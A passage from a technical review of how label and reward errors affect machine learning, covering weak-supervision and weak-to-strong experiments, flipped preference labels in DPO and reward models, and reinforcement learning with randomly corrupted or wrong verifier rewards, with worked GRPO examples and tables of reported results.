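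The network had little opportunity to memorise false hashtags because it had roughly ten hashtags to learn for every parameter and saw each image only about twice. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the robustness to underfitting. Training with many passes through a small dataset could give a much worse result.

The final classifier also learned from ImageNet's labels, so the experiment measures how much the noise damaged the network's features. The noise might do more harm to a system trained only on hashtags. The 2021 review concludes that developers should generally spend money on labels for the final task instead of on cleaning the pretraining labels. The experiment only weakly supports that advice, because it replaced labels at random, while real hashtag errors can repeat across similar photographs.

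### Random errors and a model's errors at a similar rate

Robinson and colleagues measured how quickly a learner improves with more data. On CIFAR-10, a residual network learned features from m weak labels. A second model then used those features to learn the task from n correct labels.

The weak labels came from one of two sources with similar error rates. The first was another network, trained on separate photographs until it was 90% accurate, whose mistakes depended on the image. For the second, the researchers replaced each correct label with probability 10% by a random draw from all ten classes, which made about 9% of the labels wrong.

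Test error fell in proportion to n^(−γ), where n is the number of correct labels, so a larger γ means faster learning. Without weak labels, γ was about 0.45, which means that ten times as many correct labels divide the error by just under 3. When the number of weak labels, m, grew in proportion to n², γ rose to 0.97 with the network's labels and 0.81 with the randomly corrupted ones. Ten times as many correct labels and a hundred times as many weak ones then divide the error by about 9 with the network's labels and 6.5 with the corrupted ones.

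The network's labels gave slightly faster learning than labels with random errors, even though the network's errors were systematic. A likely reason is that a network's predictions are a fixed function of the image, so another network can learn them almost exactly, while random replacements are unpredictable. The paper's theorem assumes that good features determine the weak label, which fits a network's predictions better than random replacements. The second model can also use the correct labels to learn to undo a consistent mistake, but a learner with no correct labels can't do this.

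Robinson and colleagues tested only one error rate, so their results give no curve of accuracy against corruption. γ is a slope, so the source with the larger γ doesn't necessarily give the lower error at every n.

### Language models trained on a weaker model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), researchers at OpenAI studied how a large language model learns from the labels of a much smaller one. They trained the small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained the larger model, the student, on those labels alone. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels.

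They report how much of the gap between the teacher and this comparison model the student recovers. In an image version of the experiment, the teacher was 56.6% accurate on ImageNet, the student 64.2% and the comparison model 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points, or 42%.

The language models came from the GPT-4 family. Across 22 text classification tasks, students recovered over 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost none of it, while students only somewhat larger than their teachers could recover over 40%. In predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%.

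These results don't show the effect of the error rate alone, because a smaller teacher makes different mistakes as well as more of them. Burns and colleagues separated the two effects in a simpler experiment. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. The teachers used only some of the features, so a student with all of them could reproduce every mistake. Students of these teachers were hardly more accurate than the teachers. When the researchers instead produced labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random, the students became much more accurate than their labels.

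In their third version, Burns and colleagues added various amounts of random error to the labels of a teacher with 300 features. The students recovered nearly all of the original teacher's accuracy, as the theory predicts. They don't identify a noise level at which the recovery fails.

They also added random errors to a teacher's labels when training whole language models, to see whether this would discourage copying. The students imitated the teacher less closely early in training but ended up no better. The paper doesn't report accuracy at each noise level, so this test can't show whether accuracy plateaus or falls as noise increases.

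Copying was a problem in the main experiments too. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. On the text tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but choosing that moment requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues expect that plain training on unlimited labels from the teacher would make the student imitate it perfectly.

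The harm from label errors therefore depends heavily on how easily a student can predict them. When Burns and colleagues wrote the teacher's answer into every question, the share of the gap that students recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. They also flipped the labels of the longest questions, and students learned these errors much faster than a weak model's ordinary ones. With random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, but the researchers warn that future models may be much better at imitation.

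### When a student can exceed its teacher

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) prove that a student corrects some of its teacher's mistakes under a certain condition. The teacher, which can be another model or a labelling rule, always gives the same input the same label, so its errors aren't random.

The argument relies on neighbouring inputs, such as a sentence and its paraphrases. Suppose the teacher mislabels a review but labels most of its paraphrases correctly. A student that gives similar answers to similar inputs can't copy the mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong, so the easiest way for it to fit most of its training labels is to correct the mistake.

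For a given class, let α be the teacher's error rate, D the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher, and N the share of inputs whose neighbours don't all get the same answer from the student. A constant c, the expansion, measures how well neighbours connect the correctly labelled inputs to the mislabelled ones. If c is 0.6, any sufficiently large group containing half of the correctly labelled inputs must have neighbours among at least 30% of the mislabelled ones. Only groups that some student could get right need to meet this requirement. When D and N are small enough, the student's true error rate is at most

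D + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αN/(1 − 2α).

With α = 20%, c = 0.6, D = 10% and N = 3%, the limit is 14%, so the student is certain to beat its teacher. A student that copied every label would have D = 0, but it would answer many neighbouring inputs differently, so N would be large and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. Their rule labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise abstained. The student was a linear classifier on features from a pretrained text model. The table gives the worst result from five training runs and a slightly tighter version of the limit.

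| True class | Rule's error rate | Expansion (c) | Student disagrees with rule | Limit on student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. The limit predicted an improvement only on negative reviews. On reviews where the rule had abstained, the student's error rates were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones.

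This mechanism should correct random errors much more easily than a teacher's own mistakes. Almost every randomly mislabelled input would have correctly labelled neighbours, whereas a teacher's mistakes tend to cluster, which leaves fewer correct neighbours. But clustering doesn't always prevent correction. Wu and Sahai's student overcame systematic errors because its features favoured the true pattern.

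The teacher's accuracy alone doesn't determine how well the student does. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study linear students that learn to predict numbers. They construct two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better in the first case because it can't represent the largest part of the teacher's error, so training filters that part out. They also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data can't always show which case applies.

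Other theoretical papers describe further ways a student can improve on its teacher. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can compensate for a teacher that overfitted its training data. They also show that a student can learn an easy part of the task from the teacher and rely on its own pretraining for a part the teacher can't learn. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find a setting in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth reduces the student's to a hundredth. The gain depends on when training stops and on the pattern to be learned, and in some cases there is none.

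*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the student for too long, and requires a teacher that is reasonably accurate and whose confidence matches its accuracy. None of these theories gives a general threshold for the share of replaced labels at which a student fails.

### Flipped preference labels

Many chatbots learn from pairs of answers, with a label that marks the better one. In one method, a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model. To test how label errors affect either method, researchers flip a fraction of the labels so that the worse answer is marked as better.

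Two studies from 2026 measured plain DPO at several flip rates. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on preference data from Anthropic and measured how often it ranked two answers correctly. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, whose original labels come from GPT-4's ratings. A separate reward model compared this model's answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well.

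| Labels flipped | Equivalent r | Ranking accuracy (*Learning Where It Matters*) | Win rate (Luo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 62.3% | 45.9% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 62.9% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 0.6 | 58.5% | 34.5% |
| 40% | 0.8 | 57.0% | not tested |

Ranking accuracy stayed level up to 20% added errors and then declined, while the win rate fell from the first increase. Neither collapsed, but the second study stopped at 30%, where correct labels still outnumber wrong ones by 40 percentage points.

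Part of the difference may come from what the two metrics measure. Ranking accuracy counts only which answer scores higher, while flipping labels also shrinks the gap between the answers' scores. A reward model usually learns the log-odds of each preference. If 80% of annotators prefer answer A, the log-odds are 1.39. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers A's share to 68% and the log-odds to 0.75, so A still ranks higher, but by about half as much.

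*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured ranking accuracy and average score difference in reward models trained on the Anthropic data. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered ranking accuracy by only 0.9 points. DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% up to a flip rate of 30% and reached chance only at 50%. But its average score difference had halved at a flip rate of about 16%. For a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, this took about 33%. Checking accuracy alone would therefore miss much of the early damage. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels carried no information, but the scores still followed the length of the answers.

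*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) provides the clearest example of performance that falls slowly at first and then steeply as noise increases. Below a flip rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Preference training still helped at a flip rate of 45%, with a win rate above one half, but it made the model worse at 50%. The steepening fits the data rule, by which a learner needs 25 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 40% as with clean labels, and 100 times as many at 45%.

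Random replacement gives similar results. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model on labels that record which answer a person prefers and how strongly. Accuracy on a standard test was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with 25% of them random, 75.7% with 50% and 53.2% with all of them random. Most of the fall therefore occurred between 50% and 100%, but there are no measurements in that range to show where it happened or how steep it was.

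The effect of flipped labels depends on the training method. Luo and colleagues developed a version of DPO that gives less weight to labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions. Its win rate was 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. It was 52.8% with no flips, so some of the gain can't come from correcting the added errors. The method may be correcting errors in GPT-4's original labels, or it may just be a better way to train. A simpler correction that used the exact flip rate recovered only part of the loss, with a win rate of 40.0% at a 30% flip rate.

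These tolerances also apply only if the flips are truly random. In *Learning Where It Matters*, flipping 10% of the labels by answer length cut plain DPO's ranking accuracy to 51.7%, compared with 62.3% for random flips. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also reports rapid losses for DPO when flips depend on the input. The 2024 study, by contrast, found little difference between the three types of noise it tested.

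### Classifiers trained on model-written labels

There is least direct evidence for ordinary classifiers trained on a language model's labels, although this is a common use of automatic labels. The closest recent test is in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, where a neural encoder lost more accuracy when uniform noise rose from 20% to 40% than when it rose from 0% to 20%. These results can't show a collapse, because even 40% is far from the unlimited-data threshold.

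The paper compares the encoder's tolerance with how often two language models label the same example differently. This disagreement rate is practical to use because it requires no human labels, but it can underestimate the error rate because it misses mistakes the models share.

Much of the other work on model-written labels tries to repair them rather than measure how much additional error a learner can tolerate. For example, *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) adjusts each label using the labels of similar texts, which raised a standard classifier's accuracy by about seven points on average. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to identify which of a weak teacher's labels can be trusted, because students generally remain less accurate than models trained on correct labels.

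Many of the preference experiments don't test automatic labels either, because the Anthropic data and the data in *Beyond Binary Preferences* start with human judgements. Among the experiments that do start with automatic labels, Mahajan and colleagues stopped at r = 0.5 and Luo and colleagues at r = 0.6. Finding where performance falls for such labels when data is limited would take runs at higher values of r.

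## Reinforcement learning with randomly corrupted automatic rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers, rather than on labels attached to fixed examples as in the experiments so far. The model writes several answers to a question, a verifier marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers marked right more likely. In mathematics the verifier usually compares the final result with a reference answer, and in programming it runs unit tests. Researchers corrupt these marks at random to find out how accurate a verifier has to be.

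### Scoring answers against one another

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same question. Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct. A perfect verifier gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, 0.43. The resulting score, called the advantage, is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. GRPO then updates the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

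Verifier errors change these scores as follows:

| Verifier's verdicts | Average advantage, correct answers | Average advantage, wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | +1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| Accepts one wrong answer | +1.29 | −0.43 | 1.72 |
| Rejects one correct answer | +1.13 | −0.38 | 1.51 |
| All eight verdicts flipped | −1.73 | +0.58 | −2.31 |

A single error in this group weakens the push towards correct answers without reversing it. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

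### Why the sign of Youden's index matters

*Rate or Fate?* works out what happens over many such steps. As before, φ and ψ are the rates at which the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers. The difference between them is Youden's index:

J = φ − ψ.

A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate has J = 0, and one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones has a negative J.

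A correct answer receives an average reward of φ and a wrong answer ψ, a difference of J = φ − ψ. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so the average advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by J/σ. If the model answers a given question wrongly with probability b, the verifier accepts a share q = φ(1 − b) + ψb of its answers, and σ = √(q(1 − q)).

The last step is to find how this gap changes b. The model's tendency to answer wrongly can be expressed as log-odds, log(b/(1 − b)). One GRPO step lowers the log-odds in proportion to b(1 − b)J/σ. A small change in the log-odds then changes b by b(1 − b) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the rate of change of b:

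db/dt = −η(J/σ)b²(1 − b)²,

where t counts training steps and η is the step size. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, b falls towards zero. If J is zero, b has no systematic tendency to change, although chance can still move it. If J is negative, the model unlearns the task and b rises towards 1.

The factor b²(1 − b)² reflects the need for both correct and wrong answers in the group, so learning is slow when nearly all the answers are correct or nearly all are wrong. If the model never produces a correct answer, b stays at 1 even with a perfect verifier, because there is nothing to reinforce.

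The condition J > 0 can hold even when most of the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time and its verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. About 12% of the accepted answers are correct. Training would fail in the model of Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, where a learner treats every example the verifier keeps as correct. GRPO can still learn, because a correct answer is more likely than a wrong one to score above the group's average.

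The verifier's accuracy is not a substitute for J either. For the same model, a verifier that rejects every answer is right 95% of the time but has a J of zero.

Random corruption shrinks J in a simple way. If an experimenter replaces a share r of the verdicts with coin tosses, the verifier accepts correct answers at a rate of (1 − r)φ + r/2 and wrong ones at a rate of (1 − r)ψ + r/2. The r/2 terms cancel in the difference, so the new index is

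(1 − r)J.

Replacement alone can therefore never make a useful verifier misleading, however large r is. Flipping a share p of the verdicts multiplies J by 1 − 2p, and for a verifier that was perfect at the start this gives

J = 1 − 2p.

Flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% thus leave J at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Above 50%, J is negative.

### A test on programming problems

*Rate or Fate?* tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter language model. The model trained for two passes (1,410 steps) over 10,239 Python problems, writing eight answers to each problem. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, which the researchers flipped at chosen rates for correct and wrong answers. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs.

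| J | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Problems solved | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Accuracy changed in the predicted direction, rising when J was positive, hardly moving when J was zero and collapsing when J was slightly negative. For positive J, the gain is roughly proportional to J, with no plateau.

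The collapse was much faster than the equation implies. At J = −0.1, the push towards wrong answers should be less than a third as strong as the push towards correct ones at J = 0.3, yet the model lost nearly all its accuracy. *Rate or Fate?* suggests this may be because the model writes longer answers as it gets worse, and the training software gives no reward to answers over the length limit. Some of those answers would have been correct, so denying them a reward would lower the real J below −0.1.

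Of the two rows with J = 0.3, the one with rejected correct answers has the better result. At the same J, learning is faster when σ is smaller. By the equation, accepting wrong answers slows learning more than rejecting correct ones while the model is usually wrong, and less once it is usually right. The model here was usually wrong, so the result fits the equation. The paper instead links the result to its formula for late training, but that formula implies the opposite.

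### Does noise only slow learning?

In the equation, b reaches zero for any positive J, so noise changes the speed of learning but not the final result. At J = 0.5, the paper's example, training should take about twice as many steps.

That factor of two holds around the middle of training, when b is about one half, but the delay grows as the model approaches perfection. b eventually shrinks as 1/t² with a perfect verifier, but only as 1/t if the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers. With 25% of verdicts flipped, so that J is 0.5, the late-training formulas imply that reaching a 1% error rate takes about four times as many steps as with clean verdicts, and reaching 0.01% takes about 40 times as many. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, the remaining gap in error rate between noisy and clean verdicts could therefore look permanent.

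The programming experiment can't show whether all the curves with positive J would reach a common endpoint. They were still consistent with one when training stopped after two passes, and the paper takes no position on where they would have ended.

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether extra computation closes the gap between training with clean and noisy rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, which contains school-level maths word problems. They varied the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately, from 0% to 50%, and had the models write 8, 16 or 32 answers per question. Comparing more answers to the same question makes each comparison less dependent on chance. Accuracy rose with the number of answers at all noise levels, but the gap persisted.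 They conclude that computation can't replace a better verifier.

A fitted equation summarises the results for each model. For the larger model, each doubling of the number of answers per group adds 3.4 percentage points, so going from 8 to 32 adds about 7. Flipping 40% of the verdicts lowers the result by about 18 points. However, the equation adds the effects of noise and group size, so the gap between clean and noisy verdicts is the same at every group size by construction. Evidence that the gap persists in larger groups must come from the individual measurements, each of which is a single run.

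Mitsuhashi and colleagues also varied the group size from 4 to 64 answers. The larger model did better with 64 answers and 30% of verdicts flipped than with 4 answers and no errors, and the smaller model did so even with 40% flipped. Extra computation can therefore more than make up for verifier errors when the clean run has a small budget, although a clean run with the same number of answers usually does better.

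Two features of the study limit what it implies for the theory. First, it increased the number of answers per question but kept training to one pass, whereas the theory concerns the number of steps. Even so, the training reward had levelled off well before the end of the pass, which counts against the idea that noisy runs merely needed longer. Second, the training penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as many RLVR systems do. With such a penalty, *Rate or Fate?* derives a different endpoint, where the pull of the rewards balances that of the penalty, and a smaller J leaves more wrong answers at that point. The theory therefore predicts a lasting gap for this setup, and the claim that noise only slows learning applies to training without the penalty.

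Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that rejecting correct answers does more damage than accepting wrong ones, but their fitted equations only weakly support this. For the larger model, the equation predicts that accuracy improves by 8.5 points when 30% of wrong answers are accepted and by 7.9 points when 27% of correct ones are rejected. For the smaller model, accepting 30% of wrong answers lowers accuracy by 6 points, compared with 2 points for rejecting 30% of correct ones. The predicted gains may come from fitting a simple curve to single runs, and the researchers urge caution about the apparent benefit of errors.

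### Errors that affect a whole group

Plesner and colleagues examined which verdicts flip together. Their average scores stayed close to the clean result with up to 20% of verdicts flipped. They trained Qwen3 8B, a newer Alibaba model, on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. The model wrote 16 answers per problem, and the reward for each answer was the share of tests it passed. In the main experiment, each error reversed every test result for all 16 answers to a problem.

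On average, such errors preserve the direction of learning. If a flip reverses the verdict on every answer, it also reverses every advantage, as in the last row of the worked example. A flip rate of p therefore multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2p. At a flip rate of 20%, the correct answers in that example have an average advantage of +1.04 instead of +1.73.

The other three kinds of error reversed the results of one test for all answers, the results of all tests for one answer, or a single test result. The table gives final scores at a flip rate of 10% for Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, a model from another Chinese developer.

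| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean verdicts) | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| All results for all answers | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| One test for all answers | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| All tests for one answer | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| A single test result | 85.2% | 86.4% |

Errors in individual answers' rewards did more harm than errors shared by the whole group, although the average reward for an answer of given quality is the same in all four designs. Most of the noisy results come from only one or two runs, but the algorithm may explain the difference. Late in training, all 16 answers to a problem are often correct. If all their verdicts are reversed, the answers still receive equal rewards, so the group has no effect on training. If the verifier wrongly rejects just one of them, GRPO strongly discourages that answer. When each answer's verdict flips independently with a probability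 of 10%, 81% of all-correct groups contain at least one such error.

The main results are also less certain than they look from the averages alone. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval for the difference from clean training extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the best score during training was 8.3 points lower than with clean training, with an interval of 3.0 to 13.7. These intervals cover variation between training runs, all tested on the same 90 problems, so they don't include the uncertainty from choosing other problems.

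At 50% corruption, the best score was 30 points below the score with clean rewards but 11 points above the untrained model's 48.7%. This gain is consistent with the theory because Plesner and colleagues left one part of the reward uncorrupted, a penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code, so the model could still learn the required format.

Other runs used separate random draws to decide whether to flip the verdicts on correct answers and on failed ones. If only one of the two flips happens, every answer in the group gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group. With both rates at 50%, the best score was 78%, compared with 60% when a single draw flipped all the verdicts half the time. The error rates are identical, but separate draws often erase the difference in reward between correct and failed answers where a single draw would reverse it. This design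 can't show whether wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected answers do more harm, because swapping their rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged for groups without a format penalty.

Plesner and colleagues also tried multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy rose from 54.0% before training to 60.0% after clean training and 60.3% after training with 30% of verdicts flipped. They ran each setting only once.

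Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found a similarly late collapse in mathematics. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems and, with a chosen probability, reversed the rewards for all four of its answers to a problem. They used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group's average reward.

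With clean rewards, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of rewards flipped, the peak was 72.02%. Lower noise levels gave results comparable to clean training, but training collapsed at 50%. Results on two harder tests followed similar trends but fluctuated more, and their peak accuracy was higher at 20% noise than with clean rewards.

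Lv and colleagues flipped rewards for whole questions because they consider errors on individual answers too mild a test. They argue that if a model writes several correct answers and the verifier rejects some, learning only slows down. Plesner and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, at least for groups of 16 and programming problems.

### Wrong reference answers

When rewards are flipped at random each time an answer is graded, the same answer can be rejected once and accepted later, whereas a wrong reference answer causes the same grading errors every time the model sees the question. The effect of a wrong reference answer depends on whether the model ever produces that answer.

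Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish inactive noise from active noise. Noise is inactive when the model never writes the wrong reference answer. The verifier then rejects every response, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model sometimes writes the wrong reference answer, the noise is active, and GRPO reinforces that answer.

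Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used a severe form of active noise. For a chosen share of the questions, they replaced the correct reference answer with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. They compared Qwen models with Meta's Llama models on mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs. Most of these experiments used 2,048 questions that the model could solve sometimes but not always.

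Most results stayed close to those of clean training when up to 30% of the reference answers were replaced. On mathematics and science, Qwen kept its gains with up to 70% replaced. Llama's results on those subjects and Qwen's results on the graph puzzles got worse starting at 50%.

A tolerance of 70% seems to conflict with a threshold at 50% flipped verdicts, but the two percentages measure different things. Let γ be the share of questions with a wrong reference answer, and h the share of the model's wrong answers that match it on those questions. Across all the questions, the verifier accepts correct answers at a rate of 1 − γ and wrong ones at a rate of γh, if the model is equally accurate on both groups of questions. This gives

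J = 1 − γ(1 + h).

If h is 1, meaning the model always makes the same mistake, J reaches zero at γ = 50%. It reaches zero at 77% if h is 0.3, and only near 100% if h is close to zero. Rahman and colleagues don't report h, so these figures are illustrative. The figures also describe only the average over all questions. On a single question with a wrong reference answer, J is −h, and the model avoids learning the wrong answer only if what it learns from the other questions carries over to this one.

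Yang and colleagues observed this carry-over when they trained Qwen3-4B with half the reference answers wrong. The accuracy of the model's most common answer at first rose about equally on correctly and incorrectly labelled questions. Later, it kept rising on the correctly labelled questions but fell behind on the others. Image classifiers often go through the same two stages.

### Memorisation and pretraining

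Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between Qwen and Llama to memorisation. When Llama trained on mathematics, its reward rose along nearly the same curve regardless of how many reference answers were wrong, so the model fitted wrong answers about as easily as correct ones.

The same difference appeared without any noise when models were trained on only eight maths questions. The table shows how soon the training reward came within 1% of its maximum and how much accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by then.

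| Model | Training steps | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points |

Llama mastered the eight questions fastest but improved least on new ones, even though its answers were more diverse than Qwen's. Rahman and colleagues also had another language model judge whether the written reasoning supported the final answer. On mathematics, Llama's correct answers passed this check much less often, which suggests that it had learned many of the answers without learning how to reach them.

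Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so the comparison alone can't show that pretraining causes the difference. Rahman and colleagues therefore tried to repair a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They pretrained some versions further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then trained every version on 43,500 maths questions, with either full worked reasoning or final solutions only. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning with 70% of the reference answers wrong.

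| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Result with 70% wrong reference answers |
|---|---|
| Meta's standard instruction-tuned model | No improvement |
| Final solutions only | No meaningful improvement |
| Worked reasoning only | No meaningful improvement |
| Further pretraining and final solutions | Modest gains |
| Further pretraining and worked reasoning | Largest gains |

This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between model families, because all five versions share an architecture. At this noise level, the model showed no meaningful gain without further pretraining and some gain with it, and worked reasoning increased the gain. With only eight questions, or with rewards based on the model's own majority answer, worked reasoning mattered more than any other step. The experiment covers one small model and one subject. It also doesn't separate the effect of worked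 reasoning from that of the amount of training text, since the worked solutions contained about 1 billion tokens and the final solutions 0.27 billion, although both are small next to the 52 billion tokens of pretraining.

### Rewards that come from the model itself

Rahman and colleagues also removed the reference answers. In one version, they rewarded an answer if it matched the model's most common answer to the question. In another, they based the reward on the model's confidence.

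Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting. Rewarding the majority answer worked only for the Qwen model specialised in mathematics. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved on science questions at first, but collapsed after about 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. Giving the same answer every time earns the full reward, even if the answer is wrong.

Youden's index, J, helps to explain why majority voting differs from random corruption. The experimenter fixes J when coin tosses corrupt the rewards, but under majority voting J depends on the model. If the most common answer to a question is right, every verdict is correct and J is 1. If the most common answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer and J is negative, so training makes the mistake more common. The average J can therefore start positive while the model gets steadily worse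 on the questions it usually gets wrong.

### Why the reported tolerances differ

The studies disagree widely about how much corruption a model can withstand:

| Study and model | What one error changes | Small loss up to | Clear loss from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rate or Fate?*, Qwen2.5-3B | The verdict on one answer | No milder level reported | J = 0.7 |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | All verdicts on a question, for one visit | 30% | 40% |
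| Lv and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | All verdicts on a question, for one visit | 40% | 50% |
| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen on mathematics | The reference answer, permanently | 70% | Above 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues, Llama on mathematics | The reference answer, permanently | 30% | 50% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | The reference answer, permanently | 10% | 30% |

Converting the percentages to J removes some of the disagreement. Flipping 40% of verdicts leaves J at 0.2, while replacing 40% of the reference answers with strings the model never writes leaves it at 0.6, three times as much signal.

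The conversion can't explain the last row, however. Yang and colleagues used inactive noise, so 30% corruption leaves J at 0.7. Yet average accuracy on six maths tests fell from 44.5% at 10% corruption to 38.7% at 30%. Losing 240 of the 800 training questions shouldn't matter much if eight questions can be enough for a Qwen model. Chance may account for part of the drop, since some of the tests are small.

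How much the model can improve also matters. Clean training added about 71 points in Lv and colleagues' experiment, 41 in Plesner and colleagues' and 8 in *Rate or Fate?*. Flipping 40% of the rewards reduced the gain by 5% in Lv and colleagues' experiment, and flipping 30% reduced it by a similar share in Plesner and colleagues'. In *Rate or Fate?*, lowering J only to 0.7 reduced the gain by more than a quarter.

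When a model improves a lot quickly, it has probably learned mostly general habits, such as working step by step and giving the answer in the required form. Every question provides evidence about such a habit, so m in the voting model is very large and random errors cancel. Lv and colleagues trained their model for 150 steps of 128 questions, so it saw at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems and can't have averaged out the errors by returning to each question many times.

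Lv and colleagues tested this idea by rewarding 40 phrases associated with careful reasoning, such as "First I need to", regardless of whether the answer was correct. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, almost as high as with 40% of rewards flipped. It later declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer. Much of the tolerance in this experiment may therefore reflect abilities that Qwen already had. Llama-3.1-8B, which improved less even with clean rewards, also tolerated noise poorly. Researchers separately dispute whether gains from uninformative or wrong rewards are real.

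Repeated visits may matter more in the experiment by Plesner and colleagues. Their model trained for 260 steps on 48 of 374 problems at a time, so it saw each problem about 33 times, with fresh errors each time. If a learner could take a majority vote over 33 visits, the vote would be right for more than 99% of problems at a flip rate of 30% and for about 88% at 40%. This is consistent with the point where the losses became large. In *Rate or Fate?*, each problem came up only twice. Repeated visits cannot average out errors in fixed reference answers, because the same error returns every time.

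The choice of score adds to the differences. Lv and colleagues report the highest accuracy reached during training, which hides any later decline. In their experiments with learned reward models, whose errors aren't random, training was less tolerant of errors than in the maths experiments. A model trained with a 75% accurate reward model did almost as well as one trained with an 85% accurate one, but a model trained with a 65% accurate one did clearly worse.

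### Correcting the rewards

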